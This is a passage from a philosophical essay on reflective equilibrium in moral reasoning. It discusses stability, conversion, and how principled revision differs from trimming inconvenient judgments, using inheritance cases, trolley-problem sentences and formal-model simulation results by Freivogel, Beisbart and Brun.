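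Cordes's example is the rule against double jeopardy in British law, which barred prosecuting someone again for an offence after an acquittal. In a hypothetical murder case from the early 1980s, the killer leaves blood at the scene, but no test can yet show whose it is, and the jury acquits the main suspect for lack of proof. Ten years later, a DNA test shows with near certainty that he was there. The rule still forbids a second trial, but many people who had accepted it came to think such results unjust. Confessions after acquittals added to the pressure to change the rule. In 2003, Parliament made an exception for serious offences where there is new and compelling evidence.

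The absolute rule against double jeopardy came into doubt without any new moral argument. Cordes expects this to be common, because a principle makes only a few features of a case relevant, whereas someone judging the case can respond to any of them. That rule applied after an acquittal regardless of the quality of any later evidence.

People could still have foreseen part of the trouble. Someone considering the rule in 1970 could have asked what she would think if a laboratory could one day prove an acquitted man guilty. Rawls's 1951 conditions would have excluded her answer because they ruled out hypothetical cases. Excluding such cases seriously weakens a test of stability, since they are the only way to test a principle against circumstances that have not yet arisen.

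A narrow equilibrium can be upset in the same way, because it also depends on facts about cases. A wide equilibrium depends on more facts, since its background theories may draw on psychology, economics or biology. Those theories give the principles extra support, but they also add ways that a discovery could upset the equilibrium.

### A test that nobody can finish

Nobody can carry out the full test, as Rawls admitted, and even the list of rival principles is open-ended. Knight argues that people should be free to build hybrids from the parts of existing theories that attract them. He adds that a theory nobody has yet proposed may reflect someone's judgments better than any familiar theory does.

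The background theories are harder still to list. According to the Harvard University handout, Daniels has to include every theory directly relevant to morality, every theory directly relevant to those theories, and so on, because a change in any of them could have consequences further along the chain. For instance, Marta may think that the estate owes the elder daughter more if she freely chose to nurse her mother. Whether anyone chooses freely may depend on whether determinism is true, which depends partly on how to interpret quantum mechanics. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, mention two rival approaches, Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory, that physicists have found it difficult to decide between. Only Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, so the choice between them has some bearing, however slight, on who should get the house.

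The handout concludes that Daniels may have brought in all the rest of philosophy. It also notes that the background theories might include the method of reflective equilibrium itself, so a person could revise the method while using it. For example, she might join a religion that considers it a fault to expose one's faith to every argument. She would then reject the wide condition and would have no reason to change her moral views because they fail it.

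Beisbart and Brun suggest treating reflective equilibrium as an ideal that real people can approach. They quote Catherine Elgin's more modest requirement that a position be "as good as any available alternative". But someone who has heard of few alternatives can easily meet this requirement, so meeting it may show little about how her view would fare among people who know more.

The idea of approaching an ideal makes sense for coherence, which comes in degrees. It is harder to apply to stability, because nobody knows how many challenges there are or what share of them a view has survived. We can still compare some views. If Marta has faced every challenge that Ines has faced, in as strong a form, and several more, her view has passed the more demanding test. But if Marta has studied rival principles while Ines has studied theories of free will, neither has clearly faced the more demanding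 test.

Someone who claims stability should therefore say what they have considered. Marta might report that she still held her rule after considering proposals to divide estates by need and to abolish inheritance, and one account of what grown children owe their parents, but that she has not looked into free will. A listener can then judge which further challenges resemble those she has faced and which are new.

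### Whether the wide condition says anything

Critics can object that a method gives no guidance if it admits every relevant argument. Peter Singer's dispute with defenders of wide equilibrium shows how this objection arises. Most people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill several other people. Singer argues that this reaction is an emotional response that evolved in conditions that no longer exist, and concludes that moral theorists should not give such judgments a central role. Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that Singer's argument can enter the process as a background theory, and that anyone who accepts it may drop those judgments.

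Singer says a method this accommodating is "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz had made a similar complaint in 1982, arguing that the method returns us to ordinary philosophical argument about the merits of various theories, and so is not a method in moral philosophy at all. Kwame Anthony Appiah, quoted in Fanselow's *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification* (2011), suspects that reflective equilibrium is just "another name for the problem", not a solution to it. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we want to know which to give up, but the method requires only that we give up one of them.

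According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon thinks the charge of emptiness is "largely correct", since wide equilibrium takes in methods that might have seemed to be its rivals. But he argues that it still excludes two positions. One treats a class of judgments or principles as justified in advance on some other basis, as when a believer puts certain commandments beyond question. The other leaves a class of considered judgments out of the process, as when a theorist refuses from the start to consult judgments about particular cases.

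The two exclusions show that the method has some content, but they concern what a person must let into the discussion and do not help predict whether her view will survive it. Beisbart and Brun think critics ask too much when they want a general theory of justification to specify which intuitions to trust. They compare reflective equilibrium with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, which does not specify which processes are reliable. Yet they also cite Rawls's phrase about surviving all feasible conceptions as an example of how he diluted the idea. They say it comes close to the advice to adopt whatever view seems best, all things considered.

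Fanselow tries to make the method more definite by adding a rule that, when beliefs conflict, a person should keep whichever contributes most to the coherence of the whole set. Someone who knew all of a person's beliefs could then, in principle, work out which ones that person should give up in response to a given challenge. This would answer Appiah's complaint, but only for people willing to let coherence decide every conflict.

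The word "reasonable" in Rawls's condition also causes a problem for claims of stability. If a person may dismiss as unreasonable any argument that might change her mind, her view meets the condition automatically. She can avoid this by naming the challenges before she considers them and saying what would count as changing her view. For example, Marta could claim that she will still accept her rule after reading the best defence of dividing estates by need. This claim is much smaller than Rawls's, but it is not empty, because it could turn out to be false.

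### Conversion

In the examples so far, a challenge succeeds by showing a person that her view conflicts with something else she believes or comes to believe. DePaul calls a method conservative if it permits only revisions that remove such conflicts, and if her initial degrees of commitment determine what she gives up. In a remark that Knight quotes, he says that once she has stated her initial judgments, anyone with the relevant rational capacities, or "perhaps a machine", could do the rest. The model by Beisbart and colleagues comes close to this, since it uses chance only to break ties.

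DePaul prefers a radical version, in which a person may revise a belief whenever reflection leads her to, however firmly she held it. The entry *Reflective Equilibrium* on Encyclopedia.com explains that she may become convinced by a rival view, such as the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche, because she finds it attractive in its own right, even though it contradicts everything she previously thought. A change to even a single belief is radical if nothing she believed before required it. If she instead gives up a general principle because it conflicts with a firmer belief, she may have to make hundreds of other changes, but none of them is radical in this sense.

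The same entry distinguishes two kinds of security for a person in equilibrium. She is safe from inside if none of her beliefs conflict, and safe from outside if she would find no alternative more compelling on due reflection. According to the entry, both versions of the method offer safety from inside, but only the radical one offers safety from outside, which is what "stable under further reflection" should mean.

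If the conservative version is right, one could in principle judge stability from the starting point. An observer who knew all of Marta's beliefs, and how firmly she held each, could work out how she should respond to any given challenge. If the radical version is right, that information isn't enough, because Nietzsche might convert one of two people with exactly the same beliefs, held equally firmly, and leave the other unmoved. Marta would therefore have to read the book for anyone to find out how she would respond.

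Something else about Marta, perhaps her temperament or upbringing, may explain her response, and a psychologist who knew enough could then predict it. But the prediction would rest on facts that are not among her judgments, principles and theories. Marta could not make it by checking how well her beliefs fit together, and neither could an observer who had studied only what she believes.

An observer who watches a conversion still has to decide whether reflection caused it. DePaul wants inquirers to consider how their lives, and the books, films and plays they know, have affected their capacity for moral judgment, and to try to ensure that this capacity is neither naive nor corrupted. Suppose Marta joins a strict religious community and comes to believe that daughters owe their parents unlimited service, so that the estate owes the elder daughter nothing for her six years of nursing. The community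 has corrupted her by the standards of her old outlook, but she used to be naive by the standards of her new one.

Elgin's position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, gives the starting point a little more authority. A person should not give up initial judgments without reason, although considerations that had no initial support can sometimes displace them. Marta would then have to explain what was wrong with her earlier view about the nursing. This requirement would expose a conversion that came only from wanting to belong, but it would not settle the matter if the community had given her reasons, because she would probably assess those reasons by the community's standards.

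Beisbart and Brun set a different limit on revision by requiring that it not change the subject. They say that someone who denies that promises have any normative force can hardly claim to have a theory of promises. Under this limit, Marta's initial judgments help to fix her question, even if they do not settle the answer. The proposal to abolish inheritance would still count as an answer, provided it specified who should get the house. A new outlook that had no implications for who should get the house would not be a rival to her rule, and her adopting it would not show that the rule had failed a challenge.

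## Telling principled revision from trimming inconvenient judgments

Beisbart and Brun's ban on changing the subject still leaves Marta free to give up almost any judgment she has about inheritance. Suppose she comes to like the rule that the eldest child should inherit everything. She withdraws her judgment that the younger daughter should get some share of the house, along with her verdicts about other families that conflict with the rule. Her principle and her judgments now agree completely. She is still answering the question of who should inherit, but she has no reason to think her earlier verdicts were wrong.

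### Agreement that anyone can reach

Beisbart and Brun point out that if nothing restricts the revision of judgments, a person can select whatever theory she likes and adapt all her judgments to it. This works for any consistent theory. In the formal model, she would get the maximum score for account, and also for systematicity if her theory had only one principle. Only faithfulness, which measures how much of her starting point survives, would count against her.

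A person whose judgments are consistent can also do the opposite, keeping them all and declaring them her principles. Beisbart and Brun reject this as well, because she has made no progress. If someone can bring her judgments and principles into agreement by changing all her judgments or none of them, the agreement alone is poor evidence that she has reflected well.

Marta was trimming, because she discarded judgments for conflicting with a principle she favoured and had no independent reason to distrust them. Trimming can be hard to distinguish from what philosophers call biting the bullet, which means accepting an unwelcome verdict because the principle behind it is so appealing. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we have to give up one of them, and sometimes it should be the judgment.

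Marta might say that the conflict itself is her reason for dropping a judgment. If a principle explains many judgments and has support from elsewhere, a judgment that contradicts it probably is mistaken, much as an astronomer with a well-tested theory will suspect a single odd reading. This is a fair reply, but its strength depends on how much support the principle had before she dropped anything. Suppose the rule about eldest children fits four of her ten initial judgments, and she drops the other six. The rule now fits every judgment she holds, even though most of her original evidence was against it. If she takes this fit as evidence for the rule, she will feel entitled to drop the next judgment that conflicts with it.

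Catherine Elgin describes this danger in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. She writes that the mutual support among views, however coherent they are, "may derive from a judicious disregard for contravening considerations." She therefore wants coherence to rest on initial judgments that have some claim to acceptance of their own. Beisbart and Brun trace a similar idea to Goodman and Israel Scheffler in the 1950s, who held that coherence can increase the credibility judgments already have but cannot create it. On this view, Marta's four surviving judgments might support each other and her rule, but the six she dropped also had some credibility, and dropping them does not remove that credibility.

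David Lewis's remark about what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room suggests a way to test whether Marta has given up a judgment. She may write in her notes that the younger daughter has no claim to the house. But if she meets the daughter at the funeral and feels indignant on her behalf, Marta probably still believes the daughter has a claim and has only left that judgment out of her notes.

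### The bystander at the switch

A small example shows how an apparently reasonable procedure can discard a judgment that nobody has criticised. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, takes four sentences from a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem. Slightly shortened, they are:

- s1: A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
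- s2: A bystander at a switch may divert a trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not shove a fat man in front of a trolley to save five workmen.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

Sentence s4 implies s1, s3 and the negation of s2. Suppose Lena starts out accepting s1, s2 and s3, with no view about s4. Her judgments are consistent, so logic alone does not require her to give up any of them.

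Freivogel weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. The table compares four states Lena might end in, with scores calculated from Beisbart and colleagues' formulas.

| Her principles | Her view of the bystander | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4 | Must not divert | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| s4 | May divert, which contradicts s4 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
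| s1 and s2 | May divert | 0.938 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| s1, s2 and s3 | May divert | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.913 |

In the first state, Lena adopts s4 as her only principle and accepts everything it implies. Her judgments match her theory exactly, and the theory has a single principle, so account and systematicity are both 1. She now denies one of her initial judgments, and the pool has four sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. The total is 0.55 + 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.9375 = 0.99375.

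In the last state, she adopts all three judgments as principles. Because s4 implies the negation of s2, accepting s2 commits her to denying s4, and she adds that denial to her judgments. Account and faithfulness are both 1. But her three principles have a content of only four sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75, and the total is 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.9125.

The two-step procedure leads Lena to the first state. She first looks for the theory that best fits her three judgments, and s4 scores 0.942 against 0.909 for the three separate principles. She adopts s4, although it contradicts one of her judgments and implies an answer to a question on which she had no view. She then looks for the best judgments given s4 and reverses her verdict on the bystander. Nothing changes after that, and the result is a full equilibrium state, which meets the strictest standard in the model.

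Account is the same in the first and last states, so only faithfulness and systematicity affect the comparison. Keeping the judgment under three principles gains 0.0625 in faithfulness and loses 0.25 in systematicity, so it scores higher overall only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. If account kept its weight of 0.55, faithfulness would need more than 0.36, leaving less than 0.09 for systematicity. Someone who chose such weights would care very little whether her principles were simple.

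Lena's reversal fits the definition of trimming. Her only reason to distrust s2 is that it conflicts with s4, which she did not believe at first and adopted because it covers her other two judgments with one sentence.

Thomson also gave up the judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley, but she had an argument for doing so. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she imagines that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to do so, and if he would not sacrifice his own life, she argues, he may not sacrifice the workman's. The argument is disputable, but it gives even someone who has never thought of s4 a reason to doubt s2. Lena and Thomson reach the same verdict, so a record of their final views would not show that only Thomson had a reason for it.

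Lena's result also depends on which principles are in the pool. Suppose we add a fifth sentence, which says that someone may divert an existing threat onto fewer people, but may not kill one person to save five in any other way. It implies s1, s2 and s3, so it covers all her judgments by itself. If she adopts it and accepts what it implies, she scores 1 on every measure and keeps her view of the bystander. A judgment that looks like an inconvenient exception may be one that nobody has yet proposed a principle for. She therefore has good reason to look for one before dropping the judgment, though she could also cheat by making up a principle just to protect a favourite verdict.

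### Losing judgments at the door

A person can also lose inconvenient judgments before she starts. Rawls allows her to discard judgments she makes hesitantly. If Lena is a little unsure about the bystander, this filter removes s2, and she begins with only s1 and s3. She again adopts s4 and accepts that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Her faithfulness score is now a perfect 1, because it compares her final judgments only with those that passed the filter. She holds the same views as before, but the score no longer shows that she gave anything up.

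Joseph Raz objected to the confidence filter in 1982, arguing that a weakly held judgment is likely to be given up during reflection but that this is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. Knight adds that the filter may increase the distortion Rawls hoped to reduce. Knight's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person with some far-right convictions who also feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty but could not say exactly what they require. The filter removes the faint judgments and leaves the convictions, though the person might have found principles on reflection that supported the faint judgments and weakened the convictions.

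Scanlon defends the filter more modestly, as a compromise between the ideal of accounting for every judgment and the practical limits on what anyone can consider. This seems reasonable as long as the person uses the filter to decide what to consider first. Lena could start with the judge and the fat man, the cases she is sure about, and return to the bystander before settling on s4. If she never returns to the bystander, she has used her hesitation to settle the question she set out to answer.

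Some philosophers would filter more strictly and admit only judgments that are already justified. Gerald Gaus calls clearly unjustified beliefs "epistemic liabilities." Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this stricter filter because the method itself is supposed to determine which judgments are justified. Beisbart and Brun suggest filtering judgments during the process instead. The person would include a theory about when intuition, memory or testimony is reliable among their background theories and use it to decide which judgments to reject.

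This leaves a record, because the list includes both the judgment and the theory used to remove it, and other people can examine that theory. But a person might choose her theory of reliability because it removes the judgments she finds inconvenient. Suppose Lena says that intuitions about switches and trolleys are unreliable because the cases are artificial. If she believes this only because she wants to keep s4, she is still trimming her judgments, but indirectly. Daniels's independence constraint, which forbids background theories that merely repeat the support a principle already has, should apply to theories of error too.

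### The charge of changing too little

Richard Brandt thought the method erred in the opposite direction. In 1985 he wrote that it seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices." Peter Singer and R. M. Hare had complained in the 1970s that prejudice, dogma and religious education shape our moral intuitions. If a person revises her judgments only enough to make them consistent, most of these influences will survive.

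Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave the best-known example in 1980. Goodman's gambler might keep his hunch that black is due and adopt the rule that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to occur. This rule accounts for his hunches about roulette, dice and coins, and he could be in equilibrium with it. Stich and Nisbett concluded that defenders of the method would have to call him justified. In *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, Ellis and McBrayer (2019) call the general form of this complaint the "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Objection". The objection is that the method has no principled reason to rely on some inputs rather than others, and that bad inputs guarantee bad results.

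In *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel turns Brandt's suspicion into a definite procedure, which he calls streamlining. If a person's judgments are inconsistent, she first removes as few as needed to make them consistent. She then finds the smallest group among them that implies the rest, takes this group as her theory, and accepts whatever else follows from it. Freivogel uses streamlining as a baseline to see whether reflective equilibrium does better, and does not attribute it to any of the method's defenders.

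Streamlining Lena's judgments produces the last state in the table. Her three judgments are consistent and none implies another, so all three become principles and she denies s4. Brandt's objection therefore applies to that state, in which she keeps all three judgments, while the objection about trimming applies to the state in which she reverses her view of the bystander. A defender of the method cannot answer both objections by showing that it permits large changes, because that is what worries the critic of trimming.

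Beisbart and Brun first answer that some critics expect too much, since no method can turn arbitrary starting points into sensible conclusions. Still, they agree that a good method should help people find and correct judgments that are unjustified in light of what else they know, and they think reflective equilibrium can do this. Judgments and principles must be consistent and support each other, and both need support from background theories. The gambler who accepts probability theory has to give up his rule, because separate spins are independent under that theory.

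Freivogel points out that nothing in wide reflective equilibrium forbids the gambler from rejecting probability theory instead, but that the gambler would then have to rebuild a theory that succeeds in a great many other cases. This makes the gambler's fallacy a rather easy case for the defence. But people with a moral prejudice often hold background theories that share it. Freivogel cites a similar objection by Strong, that background theories may themselves result from bias or historical accident. For instance, a man who thinks daughters should inherit less than sons may also believe that women cannot manage property, which would support his prejudice.

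Beisbart and Brun also deny that respect for initial judgments requires a person to change as few as possible. She may go beyond streamlining and revise a judgment for reasons unrelated to inconsistency, because she also wants her theory to be simple, broad, precise or easy to apply. Lena reversed her view of the bystander for such reasons, since s4 was attractive only for its simplicity and scope. Someone who thinks morality is complicated may well deny that simplicity is a good enough reason to reject a moral verdict.

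Another reply is that bad starting points may prevent a person from reaching equilibrium, or "garbage in, nothing out." In the formal model the process always stops, so this could mean that she stops short of equilibrium, but not that she goes on forever. But a neat and consistent set of prejudices would not prevent her from reaching it. If Lena's judgments had all favoured one ethnic group and a single principle had implied them, she would have reached full equilibrium immediately.

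Brandt's deeper objection was that believing something firmly is different from having good grounds for it, so we need a reason to give any credibility to the judgments a person happens to hold. Beisbart and Brun reply that people's sense of what is credible tracks actual credibility reasonably well, and that anyone who is not a sceptic about justification must assume so. This may be true of people's beliefs in general, but it is less reassuring about judgments we have reason to suspect, such as those about a group the person has been brought up to despise. For these judgments, the method needs a theory of error or some contact with people who judge differently.

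### What the simulations show about large changes

Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests Brandt's charge on the formal model. It combines 225 structures of sentences and inferences with 25 sets of initial judgments and two sets of weights, for 11,250 set-ups. It compares the results with those of two deliberately cautious procedures. One is streamlining, and the other keeps the initial judgments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random.

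Freivogel asked how far the final judgments were from the initial ones, whether inconsistencies survived, and how simple a basis the final judgments had. The answers depended on the weights. In one set of results, the model's final judgments stayed closer to the initial ones than streamlining's did, but the model was worse at removing inconsistencies than the procedure that drops a judgment at random. In the other set, it did better on both counts. The basis for its final judgments was about as simple as streamlining's in the first set and simpler in the second. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, provided that account and systematicity are weighted heavily.

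At least for the model, this answers Brandt's claim that the method can only reshuffle initial views. It is less reassuring about prejudice, because the sentences in the simulations had no content and inconsistency was the only flaw Freivogel could look for in a starting point. A person who consistently undervalues the interests of younger daughters would have counted as having nothing to correct. Distance from the starting point is also an ambiguous measure, because it increases whether a person abandons a prejudice or trims a sound judgment. Lena moves further from her initial views by reversing her verdict on the bystander than by streamlining, and on this measure the larger move counts in the method's favour.

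The weights that protect the model from Brandt's objection also make trimming more likely. *Virtuously Circular* reports another set of simulations, in which Freivogel looked at fixed points that were also global optima. On average, the judgments matched the content of the theory exactly in 93% of these when account had more than three times the weight of faithfulness, and in 13% when account had no more weight than faithfulness. Freivogel and Cacean's *Summary* reports a proof that, in versions of the model that do not square the penalties, every global optimum has a perfect match whenever account outweighs faithfulness. A perfect match excludes any judgment that the theory does not imply, however good that judgment is.

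Giving faithfulness more weight doesn't avoid the problem. Freivogel proves that if the weights of account and faithfulness are swapped, each global optimum with a penalty on either measure has a counterpart with the same theory and the same score, but with the penalties moved from one measure to the other. For Lena, the swapped weights are 0.10 for account and 0.55 for faithfulness. The best state is then the second one in the table, in which she keeps s4 as her principle and still thinks the bystander may divert the trolley. This state contains an open contradiction, but it now scores 0.99375, the same as the trimmed state did before. Freivogel concludes that we cannot use scores under different weights to determine which of two states is better justified. We also cannot use them to determine whether Lena had a good reason to change her mind.

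### Drifting towards a verdict

So far Lena has known what she was giving up. Experiments on legal decisions suggest that people often change inconvenient assessments without noticing. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon gave college students a libel case in which a company was suing an investor for posting a damaging message about it on an electronic bulletin board. The case raised several separate disputes, including whether the message had caused the company's troubles and whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network.

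The students rated general arguments on these points before they saw the case, and again after reaching a verdict. Their ratings shifted towards the arguments for the side they had chosen, whether that was the investor or the company. Whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper has no obvious bearing on whether this message caused any damage, but by the end the students' answers to such questions tended to favour the same side. When Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall their first ratings, the students remembered ratings closer to their final positions than the ones they had given.

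In *The Emergence of Coherence over the Course of Decision Making* (2001), Simon, Holyoak and two colleagues found the same drift in students whom they had told to put off the decision, and even in students asked only to memorise or understand the case. This suggests that the students were not merely defending a decision they had already made. Holyoak and Derek Powell later argued, in *Deontological Coherence* (2016), that everyday moral reasoning works in much the same way, with people's views about facts, rights and duties adjusting to one another as they form a verdict.

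These results count against treating felt agreement as a sign of careful reflection. A person who deliberately adjusts her principles and judgments to fit each other may not be able to tell how much of the final fit came from that work and how much from adjustments her mind made unprompted. The libel case was roughly balanced and the students had no stake in it, so firm convictions, such as that slavery is wrong, may drift much less. Hesitant judgments are the most at risk, but Rawls's filter would have removed them anyway.

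Because of these errors of memory, Marta cannot rely on remembering what she used to think to tell whether she trimmed her judgments. She needs to write down her judgments, including those she is unsure of, before she considers any principle, and note how confident she is in each. She can then count how many of the original judgments her principle fits, and explain why she dropped any of them.

She could also consult people who have no principle to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Baderin's proposal that philosophers test their theories against the public's judgments about particular cases, since philosophers' own judgments are hardly independent of their principles any more. On this proposal, a philosopher may reject the public's judgments, but if she never adapts her theory to them, we may doubt that she is seriously looking for an equilibrium. The public can be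 prejudiced too, so widespread disagreement should lead Marta to reconsider a judgment she dropped, but not necessarily to restore it.

### Checking a discarded judgment

Suppose Marta's list shows that she once thought the elder daughter should get more than half the house, and that she now accepts equal shares without exception. She should first ask whether she would have any reason to distrust the old judgment if nobody had proposed the rule of equal shares. If her only reason is that the judgment breaks the rule, she has trimmed it, unless the rule has strong independent support. But if she has concluded that the nursing was a gift, she has a reason about the case itself, which would remain even if she gave up the rule.

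Next Marta should apply the same reason to judgments she would like to keep. If help within a family is a gift that creates no claim on the estate, the son who turned down a university place to run the family shop has no claim either. If she still wants to compensate him, she has to find a relevant difference between the shop and the nursing. Perhaps his parents promised him the shop, and nobody promised the elder daughter anything. If Marta can't find a difference, she was using the argument about gifts only where it suited her.

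Philosophers can fail this check as easily as anyone. Singer distrusts the common verdict about the man on the footbridge because of its evolutionary origin. Yet, as Beisbart and Brun observe, he also relies on some basic moral principles that he calls "rational intuitions", and Stich and Nisbett call it "completely obvious" that the gambler's rule is invalid. There may be a good reason to trust Singer's rational intuitions more than the footbridge verdict, but he would need to show that evolution and upbringing do not explain them equally well. Until he does, an opponent can fairly ask why his argument does not also count against them.

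Finally, Marta can wait and see whether the old judgment comes back. This is Lewis's test, and to give the judgment a fair chance to return, it needs a new case that she hears about when the rule is not already on her mind. A year later, a colleague tells her about a man who gave up his work to look after his father and then had to split the estate with three brothers who never visited. If she immediately thinks that he was cheated, she accepts the rule less firmly than she supposed.

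But a thought can keep coming back to Marta after she has stopped believing it. Beisbart and Brun distinguish what a person accepts from what merely seems true to her, and say that an intuition she considers false should not enter the process. A statistician at the roulette table may still feel that black is due, but does not bet on it and can explain where the feeling comes from. If Marta still feels that one brother should get more, but would advise the four to divide the estate equally and can say what misleads her about such cases, she has revised her view. If she would quietly tell the other three to give him more, she still holds her old judgment.

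## Repeating the process: order, ties and more than one equilibrium

Suppose Marta has passed every check so far. Her judgments fit her amended rule, she has weighed it against serious rivals, and she can give an independent reason for each judgment she dropped. She might still hold the rule only because her friend happened to ask about the elder daughter before asking about the son in the family shop. If the friend had asked about the son first, Marta might have settled on a different rule and been equally content with it.

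Her equilibrium would then be route dependent, meaning that it depended on the order of her steps or on how she broke ties. To detect this, she has to find out where other routes would have taken her, because she can't tell from her current view alone.

### Two resting places for Ines

Ines's five judgments about estates led her to the rule of need, but she could just as easily have ended with the rule of equal shares, because chance broke the tie at her first step. If the tie had gone the other way, she would have reversed her view of the Duarte son instead of her view of the Bergs, and dropped her judgment about Miss Evans instead of the one about the Adlers, with the same final score.

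| Question | If chance picks need | If chance picks equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Should children always inherit equally? | No | Yes |
| Should relatives always inherit according to need? | Yes | No |
| Should the Adlers inherit equally? | No view | Yes |
| Should the Bergs inherit equally? | No | Yes |
| Should the Cohens inherit equally? | Yes | Yes |
| Should the Duarte son get more? | Yes | No |
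| Should Miss Evans's poorest cousin get the house? | Yes | No view |

Each column is a full equilibrium state, and by the model's standard Ines has no reason to leave either. So her state is at rest, but she could have come to rest in the other one instead. Whether other people would reach her state is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the judgments they start from.

People who call a moral view stable often suggest that it will last, that it is the only view this person could have settled on, and that others would settle on it too. These claims need different evidence. Marta can test whether her view would last by exposing it to new challenges. She has to repeat her reflection in different ways to learn whether she could have settled on another view, and someone has to study other people to learn whether they would settle on hers.

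### Where the routes divide

Ines faced an exact tie because the model counts every sentence equally. People rarely face exact ties, but they often face several revisions that seem about equally good. Suppose Paul believes that nursing a parent is work, that an estate should pay for work done for the dead person, and that this estate owes nothing to the elder daughter, who nursed her parent. Giving up any one of these beliefs would restore consistency. If he denies that nursing is work, he can still pay the son who ran the family shop, but if he denies that estates should pay for work, the son gets nothing extra. Paul can't decide by logic alone which belief to drop, and his choice affects his judgments about families he has not yet thought about.

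*Reflection without Equilibrium* (Daniel Bonevac, 2004) approaches the problem through the theory of belief revision. Freivogel cites two critics, Bonevac and McPherson, who argue that the result of the process depends on the order of operations or on which of several permissible adjustments a person makes. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson adds, citing Bonevac, that formal procedures without this dependence typically have other objectionable features. Paul's case suggests why, since he could avoid an arbitrary choice by giving up all three beliefs but would then lose two that he may have had no reason to doubt.

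McPherson's own objection concerns the order of arguments. Someone who pursues Rawls's ideal has to consider all the reasonable arguments in some order, and one that persuades her early may change how she responds to later ones. If so, there may be no fact about what she would believe in wide equilibrium, only about what she would believe after considering the arguments in a particular order. McPherson cites experiments in which the order of two cases affected people's verdicts, and thinks it very plausible that the many possible orders would not even lead to similar theories. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since an effect on two verdicts given minutes apart might disappear over years of reflection.

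McPherson also describes someone in wide equilibrium as "dialectically invulnerable", because she has already considered any reasonable argument one could put to her. If order matters, having considered the arguments does not seem to be enough. Suppose Marta rejects the case against inheritance because she believes that people may do whatever they like with their property, even after death. Later she gives up that belief but does not reconsider the argument. She has considered it once, yet it might now persuade her. To become invulnerable, she would have to reconsider the old arguments from her new position and find none of them persuasive. Even then, someone who began with the same beliefs but heard the arguments in another order might be just as invulnerable while holding a different view.

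### Reflection that does not settle

Going through the arguments again might also change Marta's mind every time. The proof that the formal model always settles assumes a fixed pool of sentences. In wide reflection, a new argument can add sentences to the pool and new inferences among them, which can lower the score of her present view and raise the score of one she has abandoned, so the proof no longer applies. She might move from equal shares to need after reading about poverty, return to equal shares after reading about resentment between siblings, and switch to need again when she rereads the argument about poverty.

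Beisbart and Brun accept that the process may not end in equilibrium. A comment in a 2013 online discussion, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, describes a person whose conclusions keep "wandering chaotically among several basins of attraction" as she reviews old arguments. A basin of attraction is a set of positions from which reflection leads towards the same final position. The comment offers this only as a possibility, and nobody knows how many people it would describe. But an observer who met such a person between two changes of mind could easily conclude that she had reached equilibrium.

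### How often ties matter in the model

Freivogel measured how often the formal model leads to more than one full equilibrium. The study used 13,000 randomly generated sets of inferences, each over seven sentences without content, and paired each set with two random groups of initial judgments. All 26,000 resulting set-ups used the weights that led Lena to give up her view of the bystander. Whenever two revisions tied, the program followed both.

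In 13,621 set-ups, at least one branch ended in full equilibrium. Of these set-ups, 10,440 (77%) had only one such end state and 3,181 had several. So in nearly a quarter of them, a person with fixed judgments, inferences and weights could reach different full equilibria depending only on how she broke ties. Route dependence may be more common than this, because Freivogel counted only full equilibria and some branches may have stopped short of one.

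To compare people with different starting points, Freivogel looked at the 2,444 pairs in which both people faced the same sentences and inferences and each had exactly one full equilibrium. The two people reached the same equilibrium in 648 pairs, about 27%, and different ones in the other 1,796. The fact that a person has only one full equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that others would agree with her.

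End states can also differ without conflicting. Freivogel calls two people's sets of judgments compatible if the sets can be combined without inconsistency. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7% had compatible sets at the start and 31% did at the end. Ines's two end states are incompatible because they conflict about the Bergs, the Duartes and both general rules.

Some of the rise from 7% to 31% may have come from pairs that became compatible mainly because one person removed her own contradictions, rather than because the two people came to agree. Each person's initial judgments were random and could contradict each other, and an inconsistent set is not compatible with any other set. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. Freivogel explains that the only theories able to cover both people's judgments were sometimes very unsystematic, so each person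 chose a more systematic theory, and the two theories conflicted.

Freivogel thinks the demand for systematicity is what makes the model increase agreement, and reports results for other weights in support. Four of the five settings are enough to see the pattern:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same end state | Compatible pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% |
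| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% |

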